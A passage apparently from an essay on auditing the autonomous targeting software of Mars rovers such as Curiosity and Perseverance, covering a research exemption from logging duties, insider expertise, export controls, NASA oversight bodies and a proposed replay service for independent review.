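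The exemption covers only software developed solely for research, which excludes some of the tools scientists use. The software in an underwater vehicle sold to both marine biologists and pipeline inspection firms would not qualify, but the logging duty would still apply only if that software counted as high-risk, for example as a safety component in certain regulated products. A general language model such as GPT-4o also falls outside the exemption, because OpenAI did not develop it solely for science. A research system built on that model might still qualify, so lawyers would have to consider the model and the finished system separately.

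Six months would also be a short time to keep a scientific record, because scientists may question a measurement years later, when a discovery elsewhere changes what they expect to find.

### Who can carry out an audit

The people who operate a rover usually have the code, the full data and the experience to understand both, so they are best able to explain its choices. They may also have reasons to defend those choices. For example, some of the engineers who evaluated AEGIS on Curiosity had also built it. This does not make their results wrong, but an outsider would have trouble repeating the work from published data alone.

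Expertise is especially hard to replace. Hazelrig and colleagues write that Perseverance has no backup for its systems engineering function and that a small number of people can have a huge effect on the mission. Development of the planner's flight software has ended, although several of its main engineers still work on the project. The team also uses three power models that it has not fully reconciled. An outside auditor could have every file and still need one of those engineers to explain why two models gave different results for the battery.

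Export controls can also limit access. JPL cleared the talk by Hazelrig and colleagues for public release, but two of its slides carry notices that their technical data fall under US export rules and that foreigners may need authorisation to see them. French scientists and engineers help operate SuperCam, the instrument that AEGIS aims, so a French reviewer with a strong scientific interest in a laser shot could still need permission to examine the software that chose the target.

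NASA has bodies with some independence from the mission. Its verification and validation programme, which has its own management, checks critical software before use, but this does not show whether a later choice was scientifically good. The agency's Inspector General can obtain internal records, and so can the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress. Neither has geologists at hand to judge whether a rover should have measured a different rock. They would have to bring in outside scientists, who might depend on the mission team to explain the data.

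A mission could make outside audits more practical by running a replay service. Independent scientists would choose which past decisions to examine, preferably at random, and ask the operator to rerun them with changes to the profile or picture. The operator would report the scores and which rock was selected, without releasing restricted code. This would let the scientists test the operator's explanations, but they would still have to trust that the operator had run the right software.

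A separate NASA centre with permission to hold the code could repeat a small share of the reruns to check this. It should also receive the original pictures directly from the mission's data system, before the rover team selects examples for the audit. Otherwise, the team could answer accurately about every choice it submitted while leaving out the ones that most needed review.
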